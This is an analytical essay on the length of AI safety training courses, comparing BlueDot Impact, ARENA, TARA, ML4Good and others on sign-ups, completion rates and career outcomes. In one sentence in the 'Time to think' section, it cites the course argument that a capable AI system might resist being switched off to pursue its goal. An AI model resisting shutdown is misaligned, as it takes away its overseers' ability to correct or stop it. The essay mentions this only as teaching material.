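ML4Good, a nonprofit that began in France, runs bootcamps for people who cannot or do not want to spend a month on training. ML4Good (2026) advertised four European camps for September and October 2026, two technical and two on governance and strategy. Each camp lasts eight days and takes about 20 people, who live together at the venue. ML4Good looks for people who have already taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course.

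Carolina Oliveira, who helped run ML4Good at the time, told Gaspar in an interview that its founder had tried hackathons, talks and online courses in 2022 before settling on bootcamps. Oliveira described ARENA as extremely technical and ML4Good as more general. ML4Good's technical camps include a lot of programming, some of it adapted from ARENA, but participants also study governance and consider what kind of work would suit them. They complete 10 to 20 hours of preparation before the eight-day camp. An average camp cost about €30,000, or roughly €1,500 for each of 20 participants.

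ML4Good's camps have also become shorter. A participant's account, *ML4Good*, describes an earlier eleven-day camp with sessions from 9 a.m. to 7 p.m. ML4Good's *ML4G is launching its first ever governance bootcamp* advertised a ten-day camp for July 2025. According to ML4Good, its spring 2026 camps took eight days. The length probably did not fall steadily, because Oliveira mentioned an eight-day camp before the ten-day one took place.

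A participant in a governance camp in Lyon wrote in *Experience report ML4Good AI governance bootcamp Lyon May* that the camp gave them a working knowledge of the field, new contacts and time to think about what to do next. They thought it was worth the time but probably too broad for someone who already wanted to do alignment research and needed deep technical training.

Universities have also begun to teach the subject in short blocks. *AI Safety and Alignment* (Barez, 2025) describes a five-day course at Oxford from 13 to 17 October 2025. Monday to Thursday each had a three-hour morning lecture, open to all Oxford students, and a three-hour afternoon lab for students on one doctoral programme. Friday was for guest speakers, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The timetable came to about 30 hours. To pass, the doctoral students also had to write a 1,500-word report on one way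 alignment can fail, due the following Monday.

The Oxford course covered the alignment problem on the first day, training methods and evaluation on the second, interpretability on the third and governance on the fourth. Interpretability therefore had one lecture and one lab, in which students swapped activations inside a language model much as ARENA participants do, while ARENA spends five days on the subject. Oxford could go quickly because it expected students to arrive knowing how to train a neural network, a skill ARENA spends its optional first week teaching.

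### ARENA's exercises on Saturdays

The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA), an Australian programme, uses ARENA's curriculum in a part-time course. Its organisers wanted to reach engineers and students who could not leave their jobs, degrees or families for a full-time course abroad. The first round ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025, with 21 participants. They met on 14 Saturdays from 9:30 am to 5 pm. Each session began with an hour's lecture, after which participants programmed in pairs with remote help from a teaching assistant. According to TARA, they also studied for an average of nearly three and a half hours between sessions during the taught weeks.

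TARA covered about one ARENA day each Saturday. At that rate the whole five-week curriculum would have taken 25 weeks, so the organisers taught only part of it. They gave transformers and interpretability five Saturdays, as many days as ARENA does, and gave the basics, evaluations and projects three each. They left out reinforcement learning, which several participants later said they had wanted. The course ran for many more weeks than ARENA but took fewer hours, roughly 140 including lunch breaks, compared with 200 for five weeks of nine-to-five days.

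Of the 19 people who completed the first round, seven thought that 14 weeks was about right, seven found it a little too long and five a little too short. TARA concluded that the length was good. That is generous, given that more than three quarters of ARENA's participants were satisfied with the length of their course. But the complaints were split between too long and too short, so they do not suggest a better length.

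TARA kept its schedule of 14 Saturdays when it expanded across Asia and the Pacific in 2026. It listed reinforcement learning among the topics for the round that began in March. For that round, it planned for each remote teaching assistant to support about 26 people in two cities. It was considering 12 cities for the second round, including Auckland and Delhi.

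## The case for short courses

Supporters of short courses are mostly thinking of people who would not start or finish a long one. Some of these people are curious about AI safety but unsure whether it suits them, and others have few free evenings. Supporters argue that more of them will commit to a week than to three months, and that fewer will drop out. They also expect those who finish to know enough to choose a next step and to take it sooner, which matters if dangerous AI is only a few years away.

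### Eight complaints about the twelve-week courses

Adam Jones gave the fullest list of reasons in the proposal for modular courses that he wrote for BlueDot Impact in September 2024. He described eight problems with the alignment and governance courses and proposed splitting the courses up to solve them. Other remedies would work at least as well for several of these problems.

| Problem | Remedy it supports |
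|---|---|
| Applicants lose interest while they wait for a course to start | More frequent starts |
| A long commitment puts people off | Fewer weeks, or separate modules |
| The application form puts people off | Open entry, at any length |
| Selection limits numbers, and applications are an imperfect guide | An open first module |
| People who take both courses repeat material | Separate modules |
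| Staff redesign similar sessions for each course | Separate modules |
| Long courses lose more people along the way | Fewer weeks |
| Participants hesitate to defer to a later round | More frequent starts, and fewer weeks |

None of the eight requires people to study less. The second comes closest, since 60 hours of work might put off as many people as twelve weeks would.

Jones wanted to catch people "while we've got their attention". When a new round started every three months, the average applicant would have waited about six weeks, assuming applications arrived evenly. Weekly starts cut that wait to a few days without changing the course. They also make it easier to defer. Jones thought participants who became busy were reluctant to wait three months for the next round, so they stayed and took part less. Those who had an emergency halfway through had to repeat weeks of material later,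 and some might never return.

Local groups found a way to add start dates while keeping a longer course. In *You can run more than one fellowship per semester*, the Hungarian organiser gergo (2023) suggested starting one group with weekly sessions and a second with an intensive week during the autumn break, then combining them for the second half of the course.

The Hungarian organiser had the impression that someone called away by an emergency during an intensive week tends to give up the whole course, whereas a weekly participant might miss one session. However, someone who drops out of the intensive course can soon try again if another round starts the following Monday.

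Jones estimated that the two courses shared almost two-thirds of their content, but that includes the project weeks, which participants could spend on different projects. The four introductory weeks alone were less than a third of each course. Taking the introduction and project only once would have cut the time needed for both courses from 26 weeks to 17, but would not have shortened either course for someone who took just one.

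Jones reasoned that a longer course leaves more time for something to go wrong in a participant's life and cause them to drop out, and added that attendance at online courses generally falls over time. The first point favours fewer weeks, but the second does so only if people lose interest as the weeks pass. If they tire with each session instead, eight sessions in eight days would lose as many people as eight sessions in eight weeks, and the provider would have to cut sessions to reduce dropouts.

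### Evidence on sign-ups

Jones mentioned that other groups that had run BlueDot's courses had seen fewer people sign up for one long course than for two shorter ones. Jones did not know whether the same was true of BlueDot's own applicants, but thought it would be easy to test.

Most of the available figures come from local effective altruism groups, whose introductory courses also consist of weekly readings and discussions. In October 2021, 49 students took part in a four-week course offered by a student group in Rotterdam, compared with 32 who had signed up for an eight-week course the year before. But the four-week course was compulsory for members and the group ran it in person, whereas the eight-week course was optional and another organisation ran it online. The organiser of the four-week course asked members whether they would have joined an eight-week one, and only one in five said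 they would. That is better evidence than the totals, although people are not very good at guessing what they would have done.

The Hungarian organiser compared the cost of recruiting for four-day and four-week courses:

| | Four-day courses | Four-week courses |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $565 | $471 |
| Applicants | 25 | 18 |
| Standout attendees | 8 | 6 |
| Cost per applicant | $22.61 | $26.19 |
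| Cost per standout attendee | $70.66 | $78.57 |

This comparison is useful because both versions had four sessions and differed mainly in pace. The organiser cautioned that they had only "eyeballed" the results, had not checked whether the differences were statistically significant, and would have put little weight on them even if they were. They added that they had marketed the programmes too differently to draw strong conclusions.

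The result is also very fragile. With one fewer standout attendee, the four-day courses would have cost about $81 per standout attendee, more than the four-week courses. In both formats, about a third of applicants became standout attendees. The safest reading is that fitting four sessions into a week did not deter people. The organiser also guessed that splitting an eight-week course in half and advertising only the first half raised applications by 10–20%.

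The organiser recommended intensive courses for university students during breaks, because people with jobs can rarely free a whole week. BlueDot Impact wanted working professionals to be able to take its Intro to Transformative AI course alongside a full-time job, so it asked for about three hours a day, with discussions in the evening if necessary. That is a heavy week for a parent or a doctor, but they don't have to take leave.

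Two groups have since tried weekend courses for people who could not commit to several weeks. EA Finland's *Organizing EA crash courses* reports that 34 people signed up in spring 2025 and 20 completed the six one-hour workshops. EA Estonia had 28 applicants for two weekends in autumn 2025, and 16 came. Many people who sign up for a short course evidently never take it, so a rise in applications exaggerates the rise in students.

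The Finnish organisers had hoped to attract busy people, but found students much more receptive than working professionals. The organisers rated their willingness to run the weekend course again at 5.5 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for the five-week course. Some disliked giving up their weekends, and others valued the closer relationships that form in a small reading group. The project took 360 paid hours, or 18 for each person who finished, though much of that time went into preparing materials that the group can reuse. EA Estonia regards its weekend course as a supplement to its seven-week course.

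Short courses are not necessarily cheap for a professional provider to run. BlueDot put the cost of its five-day introduction at roughly £600 per participant, or about £40 per advertised hour.

### The application form and the certificate

Only about half of the people who reached BlueDot's application form from LinkedIn advertisements completed it. Jones acknowledged that some of the others would not have taken a course even without a form. People who came from advertisements were also an unusual group. Jones (2024), in *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, noted that most participants came through referrals and that paid advertising had performed poorly. Someone whose colleague recommends a course is probably more willing to fill in a form than someone who clicks on an advertisement.

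A shorter course with the same application form would lose many of the same people, and BlueDot kept an application process for its five-day courses. Lens Academy, another provider of free online courses, has removed its own. Lens Academy's *Announcing Forecasting, Modeling, and Shaping AI Futures*, from August 2026, describes a follow-on course over six weeks or five days that anyone can join without applying.

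Jones also thought that BlueDot was turning away good people. Its criteria picked strong participants, but borderline applicants would have been easier to judge after seeing how they handled the first few sessions. BlueDot now relies more on the application form. Ang (2026), in *Is the AGI strategy course right for you?*, explains that BlueDot uses applications to predict how people will behave in a discussion group, and has rejected people with impressive CVs who wrote three words. That seems a fair test of effort, but it is worse at identifying people who would be good in a discussion but write badly. An open first module would help those people.

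Open entry would have let almost anyone earn a BlueDot certificate, and employers might then have trusted the certificates less. Jones's main answer was to make clear what each certificate represented. Jones also pointed out that people already listed BlueDot courses on LinkedIn after taking a version run by someone else or working through the materials alone. BlueDot could have offered the introduction without a certificate, but Jones expected this to make the course seem less valuable, especially to students who came through its marketing.

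The first answer depends on recruiters reading certificates closely, and many will notice only the name BlueDot. But the worry is about open entry, so it would also apply to a twelve-week course that admitted everyone. BlueDot largely avoided the problem by continuing to select participants. However carefully it chooses them, an employer still learns less from a certificate for 15 hours of study than from one for 60 hours and a finished project.

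### The argument from urgency

If AI could become dangerous within a few years, it seems better to train people quickly. BlueDot Impact cited the pace of AI progress when it redesigned its courses in 2025. It wrote in a post that OpenAI's o3 had done better on tests of coding, mathematics and reasoning than even experts expected, and that progress was clearly not going to slow down. However, that was an argument for teaching more, and BlueDot did not argue for shorter courses in the post.

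o3 could not have prompted the first five-day courses either. OpenAI announced the model on 20 December 2024, a week after the first Alignment Fast-Track had ended and more than three months after Jones's proposal.

BlueDot came closest to arguing from urgency in its advertisements. Its advertisement for Intro to Transformative AI described the risks and opportunities of AI as "evolving at unprecedented speed" and offered an intensive week to people who wanted to learn rapidly. *Fast-track your path to technical AI safety research* (Dewi, 2024) similarly began with the rapid growth in AI's power, then invited people to "accelerate" their understanding in five days. Neither advertisement explains why a faster course would lead to more or better safety work.

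Speed can also justify a much longer course if people take it full-time. BlueDot Impact advertises its Deep Field Fellowship as "Years of AI safety context in eight weeks".

The strength of the argument depends on how much time is left. Jones's *Why we run our AI safety courses* (2024) called transformative AI "a realistic possibility within 10 years". Helen Toner's *"Long" Timelines to Advanced AI Have Gotten Crazy Short* (2025) observed that even experts who had once dismissed concerns about advanced AI now expected human-level systems within decades. Two months would hardly matter over several decades. BlueDot Impact's *Startup studio* sets a much earlier deadline of 2030, by which it estimates the field will need 100,000 people working full-time on AI safety to prevent the worst outcomes, up from about 2,000. By December 2026, that deadline was about three years away.

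A target that large mainly supports training more people. In 2025 BlueDot said it had trained about 5,000 people since 2022, across all its subjects. Even if all of them had found jobs in AI safety, they would have made up only a twentieth of the 100,000. When BlueDot set out the 2030 target, it already planned to go beyond courses by recruiting experienced entrepreneurs who could start new organisations.

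### What two months are worth

A newcomer who took the introduction and the Alignment Fast-Track in consecutive weeks finished ten weeks sooner than someone who took the twelve-week course. Four of those ten weeks had been for the project, so two months is a reasonable, if slightly generous, estimate of the time saved.

According to BlueDot Impact's *Case for support 2024-2026*, 5% of the students in its January 2022 alignment course were working on AI safety when they started, and two years later 37% were in AI safety roles that BlueDot considered impactful. About 32 in every 100 had therefore moved into the field, whether or not because of the course. If they moved at an even rate, they took roughly 12 months on average, and a course two months shorter might have reduced that to ten.

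The time saved would vary between graduates, because many next steps have fixed dates. Suppose a fellowship accepts applications every six months. A graduate who finishes two months earlier has a one-in-three chance of making an earlier deadline and starting six months sooner. The average gain is still two months, but two-thirds of graduates gain nothing.

The table applies these figures to 100 participants, 32 of whom enter the field, and compares the work each entrant could do before transformative AI arrives. The first row uses the part of Jones's ten years that remained in December 2026, the second uses BlueDot's 2030 deadline, and the third uses a more pessimistic assumption.

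| Time left | Work per entrant, longer course | Work per entrant, shorter course | Gain | Entrants the shorter course could lose and still come out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 84 months | 86 months | 2% | 0 |
| 3 years | 24 months | 26 months | 8% | 2 |
| 2 years | 12 months | 14 months | 17% | 4 |

With eight years left, the shorter course would do more harm than good if it led even one fewer person in 32 to enter the field. With two years left, it would still be the better choice if four fewer in 32 entered. Urgency is therefore a good reason for short courses only if very little time is left or the shorter course is almost as effective.

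Higher sign-ups could easily matter more than speed. If a shorter course attracted 10% more participants and the same share of them entered the field, the extra people would add about 10% to the total work done, which is more than the gain from speed in the first two rows. A 10% increase in participants is at the bottom of the Hungarian organiser's range for splitting a course. But BlueDot already rejects more than half of applicants to AGI Strategy, so extra applicants would help only if BlueDot opened more places or if the new applicants were better than the people it now accepts.

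## The case for longer courses, and the view that length matters little

Most defenders of slower courses run or support local groups. They know their participants personally, often work as volunteers, and want participants to stay involved after the last session. Other organisers think length matters little and that results depend mainly on whom a provider admits, whom participants meet and what help they get afterwards.

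### Organisers who chose a slower pace

AI Safety Collab is a project of the European network ENAIS that lets local groups share one introductory course. It scheduled eight weeks of teaching and an optional four-week project phase, from August to October 2025, in its call for local organisers (AI Safety Collab, 2025). Participants took either a technical track, based on an open textbook called the AI Safety Atlas, or a governance track, based on BlueDot's materials. The central team supplied templates and trained facilitators. Local organisers advertised the course, found facilitators if they could, and met the most enthusiastic participants one-on-one afterwards. CeSIA, the French centre behind the Atlas, lists a course by AI Safety Hungary with the same structure.

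For its next round, in January 2026, AI Safety Collab cut its teaching from eight weeks to four, plus an orientation week. It gave no reason in its announcement and did not mention a project phase. Participants still had a week between meetings, so most arguments for a slow pace also apply to the new version. But the change makes it harder to argue that newcomers need eight weeks.

TARA, the Australian programme, ran on Saturdays so that people could keep their jobs or continue their degrees. The Sydney AI Safety Fellowship takes ten weeks for a different reason. Its organisers think that other programmes mostly try to advance people's careers as fast as possible, whereas they treat careers as a secondary aim. They want fellows to understand the situation well enough to decide where they can help, and they spend much of the discussion time on how anyone can know what advanced AI will be like.

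### Time to think

*We need alternatives to Intro EA Fellowships* (2021), by a student organiser at the University of Pennsylvania, argues for faster introductions to effective altruism but also gives one of the fullest cases for the eight-week format. It argues that people who meet the arguments one at a time, week by week, can read further, talk to friends and work out what confuses them. They also have longer to think before changing careers. The organiser's parents would have been upset if their child had chosen a new career after a three-day retreat, and the organiser would have been a bit suspicious too.

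AI safety courses include, for example, the argument that a capable AI system might resist being switched off because it could not achieve its goal once it was off. A newcomer may sense that something is wrong with this argument but need several days to say what. By then, an intensive course has moved on to solutions for a problem the newcomer does not yet believe exists.

A commenter on the Pennsylvania post thought that people could not properly absorb such ideas from brief summaries, and pointed out that books change people's worldviews more often than talks or articles do. The comparison with books supports more hours of study at least as much as more weeks.

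Someone who finishes a course in six days can still think for two months before resigning from a job, but they would have to do it without the group. BlueDot's intensive courses reach the unit on contributing to the field less than a week after the first session.

Slow courses also waste some time. The Pennsylvania organiser had seen groups end a meeting with enthusiasm and a list of things to follow up, then spend part of the next session warming up again after a week of coursework. An organiser at the University of Chicago had not noticed this problem and thought the interruptions were useful, because life after university is just as busy and a student who keeps coming every week during term will probably stay involved later.

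### Becoming part of a group

Supporters of weekly courses also expect participants to form closer ties over two months than over a week, because they have time to go to dinners, meet organisers individually and get used to turning up. AIS Collab Germany, a related programme, asked participants in two eight-week rounds to rate the sense of community out of 10, and the average scores were about 8.9 and 9.1. These scores are impressive given that most of the groups met online, but only about 18 of 63 active participants answered the survey in the first round and about 8 of 60 in the second. People who felt no connection to their group were probably less likely to reply.

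Intensive events can create strong ties too, at least in person. A commenter on *Intro fellowship as retreat*, a post about teaching an introductory course at a retreat, agreed that people who travel to such events make strong connections, but thought they struggled to maintain them after going home. The commenter had an interest in that conclusion, because they were promoting an online space for working together. A five-day online course may lack both the shared meals of a retreat and the months of contact of a longer course.

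Weekly meetings don't guarantee that people will stay, either. In the same discussion, the retreat's organiser said they most often heard that 10% of participants in ordinary weekly courses remained involved. This figure came from conversations with organisers at Stanford and Harvard, who defined involvement differently. An organiser of the four-week course in Rotterdam thought friendships came mostly from social events and working together, and that a short course could lead into both.

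### People with jobs, and volunteers

Few employed people can free a whole week, which is why BlueDot kept its first five-day introduction to about three hours a day. Its newer intensive courses ask for much more:

| Intensive course | Hours a day | With an eight-hour working day |
|---|---|---|
| Intro to Transformative AI | about 3 | 11 |
| AGI Strategy | 5 | 13 |
| Technical AI Safety | 5 | 13 |
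| Frontier AI Governance | nearly 7 | nearly 15 |

Most employees would have to take leave for the last three. As BlueDot added material to its courses, the intensive versions became less practical for the working professionals it had wanted to reach.

Facilitators have the same difficulty. The Hungarian organiser who compared four-day and four-week courses found that people with day jobs could give two hours a week much more easily than eight hours in one week. Local groups rely on such people, and AI Safety Collab could not afford to pay facilitators in its January 2026 round. In The Field Building Blog's *Your group needs all the help it can get (FBB #1)*, gergo suggested that members without time to run a local group could still lead one or two discussion groups in a shared course.

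A provider with more money can get around this by paying mentors. BlueDot Impact pays mentors on its technical project course $250 a session for about five hours' work. Someone who earns a living partly from teaching can set aside a week to mentor, but a researcher with a full-time job may still have to refuse.

A missed session is also harder to make up in an intensive course. Suppose a participant in Technical AI Safety spends Tuesday at the hospital with a sick child. Each unit has two to three hours of reading and writing, so they have to do four to six hours of work before Wednesday's two-hour discussion. In the part-time version, they would have a week to do it. The Hungarian organiser recommended leaving Wednesday free in a four-session week so that people could catch up, but BlueDot's six-day courses have little room for a free day.

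### Does the part-time option settle the matter?

BlueDot can reply to most of these arguments that participants can choose the part-time version. The arguments are therefore strongest against a provider that offers only the intensive format. They do not show that BlueDot should stop offering its intensive courses, unless people tend to choose the pace that suits them worse.

This reply applies less well to projects, which need calendar time as well as working hours, particularly if they involve experiments. An experiment may run overnight and fail, or a mentor may take two days to answer a question that determines the next step. BlueDot seems to accept this, since its Project Sprint still runs over several weeks and, unlike the taught course, has no six-day version.

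The remaining problem is the second application. Even when the project came straight after the teaching and was required for the certificate, only half of the participants in the June 2024 round completed it, according to Jones, up from 36% in the previous round.

The German courses show how little an optional project phase can achieve. The two rounds had 123 active participants in total and produced at most six projects. Those participants had gone straight from an eight-week course into the project phase, as supporters of the long format recommend. The programme accepted almost everyone who applied, so its participants may have been less committed than BlueDot's, but the difference in project output is very large. The German organisers concluded that they should make projects compulsory and offer a small prize. The Better Futures Fellowship, a nine-week programme on how to make the long-term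 future go well, now requires every fellow to publish something during its four-week project phase.

A certificate requirement therefore probably matters more than the length of the taught course. BlueDot dropped that requirement when it separated the project from the teaching, and the part-time version of Technical AI Safety does not restore it. To judge the effect of this change, BlueDot would need to compare the share of graduates who complete a Project Sprint with the old figure of one half. A lower share would not necessarily mean worse results, because people who apply a second time may do better projects.

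### A talent pipeline

BlueDot Impact says it runs "a talent pipeline, not just a course". Staff look for promising people during the course and introduce them to hiring managers and the heads of fellowships. Graduates join an online community where members share job leads. Anyone can do the reading for free, and Ang tells prospective applicants that they are applying for access to this community of more than 8,000 people.

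BlueDot also gives people money. The table shows the two largest programmes listed in BlueDot Impact's *Grants* in November 2026, with the average calculated from the totals:

| | Rapid Grants | Career Transition Grants |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A project, event or test of an idea | Moving full-time into AI safety or biosecurity |
| Size | Up to $20,000 | $20,000–$200,000 |
| Number awarded | 1,359 | 84 |
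| Total | $4.3 million | $5.3 million |
| Average | about $3,200 | about $63,000 |

Rapid Grants began mainly as a way to pay for computing power. BlueDot Impact's staff came to see them as "small, focused bets on talented people" and sometimes approached people to suggest they apply, according to *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*. Career grants come with introductions and regular advice as well as money, according to BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants*.

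The average career grant would pay for dozens of places on the five-day introduction, at roughly £600 each. If BlueDot is right to spend that much on one person, choosing the right person matters far more than whether they studied for one week or eight.

A commenter on the Pennsylvania post thought that self-motivated people could learn from books and podcasts and did not need a course, but lacked a way to meet people in the field. The Pennsylvania organiser replied that even motivated students get distracted and need slightly more structure than that.

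Participants in the longer programmes also value structure. One person at ARENA's summer 2026 round said that, when it came to learning the material, the main benefit was that ARENA had "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", not that they learned much faster than they could have alone. On average, participants in TARA's first round put their chances of finishing ARENA's curriculum alone at 42%. TARA also gave them a financial reason to finish, taking a deposit of A$150 and returning A$165 to those who did.

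These comments support having a course, but they don't show that its length is unimportant. If people need the structure of a course to get through ARENA's exercises, the course has to last as long as the exercises take.

The evidence that learning alongside others in person helps is also suggestive at best. ARENA's summer participants rated the shared London office 9.4 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.8 for their enjoyment of the whole programme. The organisers of the Sydney fellowship thought their online round was much less effective than the in-person round before it, but they called this a subjective judgement, and the earlier round had only five fellows.

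### How long it takes to judge people

Selective admissions can make a course of almost any length look good. Leaf, which teaches teenagers about doing good with their careers, chose 368 students from 3,901 applicants for its five-week winter courses in 2026, and 87% earned a certificate. ARENA received 571 applications for its summer round, and 26 people finished it. Students chosen from so many applicants might well have completed a shorter or longer course too.

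But it is hard to tell early on who will do well. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, discusses a senior researcher who rated 60 junior AI safety researchers and later revised the ratings. The average rating on the ten-point scale barely changed, but individual ratings commonly moved by more than a point either way. The two junior researchers who turned out best were first rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

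If first impressions are unreliable, a provider should watch people for longer before deciding whom to help, which is a difficulty for the view that length matters little. The Pennsylvania organiser thought three weeks would be enough to find most of the promising students, but accepted that this would miss some. An intensive course gives a facilitator as many hours with each person as a part-time course does, and so a similar chance to judge how they argue, but no chance to see whether they are still interested two months later.

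A shorter course gives BlueDot less time to judge participants' persistence, but small grants can partly make up for this. BlueDot would probably learn more about someone's persistence by giving them a few thousand dollars for a month of independent work than from another four weeks of discussion.

### Does the curriculum still matter?

If most of a course's benefit comes from selection, the company of other participants and follow-up, it is unclear why BlueDot Impact needs to teach anything in particular. It could gather the same people for a week of dinners and then offer grants to the best of them. BlueDot's rules partly support this objection, because they do not require grant applicants to have taken a course.

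The best reply is that the other parts of the pipeline depend on the teaching. A facilitator can hardly spot a promising safety researcher without talking to them about safety, and a hiring manager has little reason to meet someone who cannot discuss the team's work. A grant applicant needs to know which problems are unsolved. BlueDot says jobs at the leading AI companies require technical fluency and a clear idea of which safety problems matter most.

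On this view, people need to reach a certain level, after which more teaching helps them less than a grant or an introduction to someone in the field. That is plausible, but the level depends on the job. A lawyer moving into AI policy might reach it in 25 hours, while an engineer who wants to study how language models work internally needs much more practice. TARA's organisers argue that BlueDot's online courses cannot provide that practice. They also regret giving their first graduates too little support and too few connections after the course, so they evidently do not think good teaching is enough.

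### Three questions of fact

The disagreement comes down to whether people finish, what they learn and whether the course leads them to jobs. Each side expects different results:

| | Supporters of short courses | Supporters of slow courses | Those who think length matters little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | More people finish, because less can go wrong in a week | Fewer people with jobs finish, because they cannot catch up | Rates are similar if admissions are equally strict |
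| Learning | People learn enough to choose a next step | People remember less and question less | Differences are small once people know enough to join the field's conversations |
| Placement | More people enter the field, and sooner | More people stay long enough to find work | Introductions, grants and admissions explain most of the differences |

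## Do more people finish a shorter course?

Providers calculate completion rates in different ways, and the choice can change the result by around 20 percentage points. AIS Collab Germany published enough detail about its two eight-week rounds to show this:

| | Winter 2023 | Summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 118 | 83 |
| Attended at least once | 63 | 60 |
| Finished | 30 | 38 |
| Finishers as a share of applicants | 25% | 46% |
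| Finishers as a share of those who attended | 48% | 63% |

The programme accepted 82 of its 83 summer applicants, so 46% of both applicants and accepted people finished. When AI Safety Collab recruited local groups in 2025, it advertised a completion rate of 63% from earlier rounds. That matches the better of the two German rounds and excludes people who never attended. Across both rounds, 55% of people who attended and 34% of applicants finished.

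AIS Collab Germany reported that 73% of accepted applicants became active in summer 2024 and 76% in its 2025 round. The comparison means little, because people had to attend a session to count as active in 2024 but only had to be assigned to a group in 2025.

Completion rates that count only people who attended can also hide some of the benefit of a short course. Suppose 100 people get places on a course that starts in three months. Thirty lose interest before it begins, 20 leave later and 50 finish. Another 100 get places on a course that starts next Monday. Only ten lose interest before it begins, 20 leave later and 70 finish. The completion rate rises from 50% to 70% among everyone who got a place, but only from 71% to 78% among those who attended, which leaves out most of the gain from the quick start. The fairest figure for comparing formats is therefore the share of people offered a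 place who finish.

BlueDot had fewer no-shows than the German programme. In its March 2024 alignment course, 93% of people who had confirmed their place reached the icebreaker, according to Jones. To confirm, they had to fill in the times they were free each week, which probably put off some people who would never have come.

### BlueDot's twelve-week courses

Jones's *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (2024) gives these figures for the March round:

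| Point in the course | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Attended session 6 | 75% |
| Attended session 7, the last taught session | 74% |
| Attended session 8, the first project session | 54% |
| Attended the last project session | 39% |
| Submitted a project | 36% |

Jones's *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (2024) reports that the average drop-out rate in the same round was 17% and that 30% of participants missed at most one session. BlueDot could accurately have advertised that 83% of participants stayed, 74% reached the end of the teaching, or 36% completed a project.

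By far the largest loss of participants came between the teaching and the project. BlueDot had put participants into new groups for the project phase, often with a new meeting time, and several facilitators thought this was a mistake. Some of the missing participants were still working, but they met their facilitator individually or skipped the group sessions to spend more time on their projects. Now that the project is a separate course, people who stop after the teaching count as graduates, so BlueDot's completion rate could have risen sharply without anyone behaving differently.

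Jones reports that 67% of participants attended session 8 in the June 2024 round, down from 71% in March. The March figure does not match the earlier figure of 54% for the same session. Jones was probably comparing the last taught session of each round (session 7 in March and session 8 in June) and using a revised figure for March.

Jones suspected that the extra week caused the drop, because it gave participants one more chance to leave or miss a session. But attendance in March had almost stopped falling by the end of the teaching. It went from 75% to 74% between sessions 6 and 7, and another drop of that size would explain only about a quarter of the difference between the rounds. If the March participants had instead left at a steady rate until 71% remained at session 7, an eighth session at the same rate would have brought attendance down to 68%, a drop about as large as the whole difference.

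The rounds differed in other ways. BlueDot used new advertisements for the June round and had revised its application form. The course ran from June to October, when many participants would have been on holiday. Some groups became so small that BlueDot disbanded them and moved their members to other groups, which frustrated people who had to change their meeting time. In the same review, BlueDot suggested that June might have been the better round, since people had stayed for an extra week. It acknowledged that it could not know how many would have attended a shorter version.

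Earlier rounds show how much completion can change when the length hardly does. Only about 44% of participants attended the last taught session of the early 2023 course, compared with 74% in March 2024. The 2023 figure is an estimate, because BlueDot was not yet tracking attendance when that year began. The project figures are firmer:

| Round | Submitted a project | Submitted a high-quality project |
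|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 17% | – |
| March 2024 | 36% | 15% |
| June 2024 | 50% | 28% |

The share of participants who submitted a project almost tripled between the March and June courses, although the June course had one more taught week. BlueDot thought changes to the project phase might have caused the improvement. It had kept people in the same groups, given them templates for their proposals and write-ups, and had them set goals and report on their progress. Providers may therefore be able to get many more people to finish without shortening their courses.

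### Losses per session and losses per week

The June figure can be used to estimate how many people might finish a shorter course. Suppose everyone attends session 1, 67% attend session 8, and the same proportion of the remaining participants leaves in each of the seven intervals. The share who stay each time is the seventh root of 0.67, or about 0.944, so about 5.6% leave in each interval.

The prediction for a five-day course depends on why people leave. If they leave because the reading is hard or the discussions are dull, the loss may depend on the number of sessions. Five sessions have four intervals between them, so the course would keep 0.944⁴, or about 80%, of its participants at any pace. If people leave because they fall ill or get busy at work, the loss depends on how much time passes. The five sessions span four days, or four-sevenths of a week, so the course would keep about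 97%.

| Course | Remaining if people leave per session | Remaining if people leave per week |
|---|---|---|
| Eight sessions, weekly | 67% | 67% |
| Six sessions, weekly | 75% | 75% |
| Six sessions, daily | 75% | 96% |
| Five sessions, weekly | 80% | 80% |
| Five sessions, daily | 80% | 97% |

The calculation assumes that losses are constant, but in the March round they were not. If that course had ended after session 6, attendance at the final session would have been 75% instead of 74%. Most of the people who were going to leave during the teaching had apparently left by then, so a shorter course would have lost most of them too.

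It also treats everyone absent from session 8 as having left for good. In the German programme's summer round, attendance fell to about 38% in weeks 6 and 7 but rose to around 48% by the end, so some people evidently came back.

Finally, the calculation assumes that a faster pace gives people no new reasons to leave. This is doubtful, because someone who misses a day of an intensive course has to do two days' reading at once. BlueDot Impact's *Policies* allowed participants in its older courses who missed their usual discussion to join another group the same week, and participants made 1,052 requests to switch groups in the March 2024 round alone. In a five-day course, they would have to find another group within hours, so the estimate of 97% is probably too high.

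Data from other online courses are only weak evidence on this question. Jones cites typical completion rates of 2–15% for eight-week online courses and 1–8% for twelve-week ones, but the longer courses may also be harder or attract different students. BlueDot's twelve-week course had a much higher completion rate than either group, even by its strictest measure.

BlueDot Impact's AGI Strategy course would provide a much better test, because its five-day and five-week versions have the same content. If dropout depends on the number of sessions, both versions should keep about the same share of participants. If it depends on the number of weeks, the five-day version should keep many more. BlueDot does not appear to have published completion rates for either version. The course page gives none, and BlueDot published no reviews of course rounds on its blog between April and November 2026. It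 does publish the total number of people it has trained, but that number rises each year whatever share of participants finish.

### Programmes that kept almost everyone

ARENA and TARA teach much of the same material in very different amounts of calendar time, and nearly everyone who starts either course finishes it:

| | ARENA, May–June 2026 | TARA, March–May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar length | 5 weeks, full-time | 14 weeks, on Saturdays |
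| Applied | 571 | 46 |
| Started | 27 | 21 |
| Finished | 26 | 19 |
| Finishers as a share of starters | 96% | 90% |

One participant left ARENA and two left TARA, so the gap between the two rates is due to a single person. If TARA had lost 5.6% of its participants each week, as in the calculation for BlueDot, only about 48% would have remained in the last week. A long course can evidently keep its participants, at least if it is small and they have good reasons to stay.

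TARA's refundable bond gave participants a financial reason to finish. Someone who left in week 10 would have lost the original A$150 and the A$15 bonus. The bond probably also kept some people who doubted they would finish from joining. TARA's attendance requirement was fairly lenient, at ten of the 14 sessions, but participants also had to complete a project to count as finishing. In BlueDot's best round, half of the participants submitted a project.

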